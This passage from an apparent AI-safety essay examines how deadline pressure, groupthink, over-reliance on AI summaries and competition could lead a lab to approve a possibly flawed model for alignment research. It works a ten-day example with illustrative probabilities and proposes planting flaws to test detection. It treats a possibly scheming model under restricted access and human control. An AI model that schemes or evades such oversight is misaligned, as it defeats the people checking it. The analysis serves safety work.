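The claim that nothing can make up for the loss is the weakest of the four premises. New evidence, AI help and preparation could each outweigh the harm from haste, but a lab would have to arrange the preparation before the time pressure began.

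### Rushed approval without any psychology

A lab whose staff are calm and thinking clearly might also approve a model on thin evidence, because waiting could put it behind its competitors. Anthropic says in its plan that decisions about ambiguous warning signs will have to take account of competition and regulation. It considers deeper investigation more prudent when a lab has reasonable assurance that others are not already taking much greater risks. In signal detection terms, competition raises the decision threshold, so the lab requires more evidence of a flaw before it holds a model back.

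Incentives could make the argument's conclusion true even if stress did no harm, because delay is likely to cost the company more during a crunch. Stress and incentives also need different remedies, since sleep may help a stressed reviewer but does not change what a month's delay costs the company. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving evidence with planted flaws to reviewers who gain nothing from a release. If those reviewers also missed more flaws when hurried, incentives could not be the whole explanation.

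### Likely, uncertain and unlikely effects

The ranking below is a judgment about which effects would matter most during a crunch, based on how consistent the evidence is and how closely the tasks studied resemble reviewing alignment evidence.

| Effect | Would it matter? | Main reason | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cut short | Likely | People with less time examine less, in laboratories and at work | Release, if the lab approves unless someone finds a flaw |
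| Premature closure | Likely | It occurs even without a time limit | Towards the first answer |
| Facts that only one member knows stay hidden | Likely | It is common even in calm professional groups | Towards what the shared facts suggest |
| Deference to a leader's early view | Likely | It is the most consistent result in experiments on groupthink | Towards the leader's preference |
| Over-reliance on AI advice | Likely | It rose clearly under time pressure when people saw the advice first | Towards the AI's verdict |
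| Attentional narrowing | Uncertain | It is common, but what people overlook is hard to predict | Caution, if an alarming result holds their attention |
| Weaker working memory | Uncertain | The average effect is small and written notes may help | Neither |
| Shift to habit | Uncertain | The effect was large, but in simple laboratory tasks | Towards the usual decision |
| Threat appraisal | Uncertain | It has only a weak link with performance | Neither |
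| Changed taste for risk | Unlikely | Larger studies of simple gambles found no average effect | Unclear |
| Greater impatience | Unlikely | The pooled effect was not significant | Release |
| Groupthink with all its symptoms | Unlikely | Most studies find only some of them | Towards the group's preference |

The likely effects come from how people search for information, hold meetings and use advice. They don't require a bodily stress response, so they could last throughout a crunch, while the effects of acute stress would come and go. Calling an effect "unlikely" means only that it deserves less attention than the others. For instance, few studies have tested choices between pure losses, so a change in taste for risk could still matter in those choices.

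Most of the likely effects strengthen whatever the lab already leans towards, which is often release when a launch date is set and the chief executive is keen. After a public scandal, the same effects could make a lab too cautious. Reviewers might fix on one frightening transcript and interpret all later evidence in light of it. A rule that every odd result needs an explanation would also cause hurried reviewers to reject more models that are sound, because they would have explained fewer results by the deadline. Excessive caution does harm too, but a lab can usually reverse a rejection more easily than it can repair corrupted research.

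### The ten-day decision

In the ten-day example, the leaders must weigh a study of the model's internals that found no problems against an audit of its behaviour that had mixed results before they let the model run the lab's alignment research. It is easy to see where each likely effect could influence their decision.

| Point in the ten days | What could go wrong | What the leaders can do |
|---|---|---|
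| The chief executive opens the first meeting | She says she expects to approve, and others follow | Have her speak last |
| The clean study arrives before the audit | The group settles on "sound" and explains away the audit | Write down what each result would mean before seeing either |
| The auditors work through the odd cases | Time runs out and the remaining cases count as harmless | Ask on the first day how long they need, and report unexamined cases as unexamined |
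| An AI summarises the transcripts | Reviewers accept a summary that leaves out the problem | Read a random sample before seeing the summary |
| The group discusses the evidence | Three people each know of one odd incident and nobody mentions it | Collect written facts before anyone gives an opinion |

After these steps, the leaders still would not know how much weight to give the clean study. A rough calculation shows why they need to know how often the study catches flawed models. Suppose that approving a flawed model does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The leaders should then approve only if the chance of a flaw is below one in 11, or about 9%. Suppose also that they initially put that chance at 20%, and that the odd audit results are twice as likely to come from a flawed model as from a sound one. The audit alone raises the chance to 33%. If sound models pass the study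 of internals 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 9% only if the study catches about 82% of flawed models.

These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the study and the audit fail independently. But the calculation turns a vague disagreement into a question the lab can partly test, by planting flaws in copies of the model and counting how many the study finds. If it finds half of them, the clean result is much too weak to outweigh the audit. If it finds nearly all of them, the case for approval is stronger, though a natural flaw may be harder to find than a planted one. A lab could get the answer within the ten days if it had built these test models before the crunch. Otherwise, building them might take all ten days.

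The leaders could also approve the model for a limited role. If the detection rate is still unknown on the tenth day, they could let the model work on tasks that give quick and reliable feedback, such as reducing known failures, measured against benchmarks that people chose in advance. People would still control the tests of the model itself and decide what the results mean for its successors. Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting safe work from an untrusted model when people can check the output well, but he regards even this as very dangerous if the model may be scheming. The lab would therefore need to restrict what the model can access, and withdraw it if the auditors' remaining cases turned out badly. Given the evidence they have at the start, the leaders should approve no more than this limited role, and the auditors could keep working after the tenth day.
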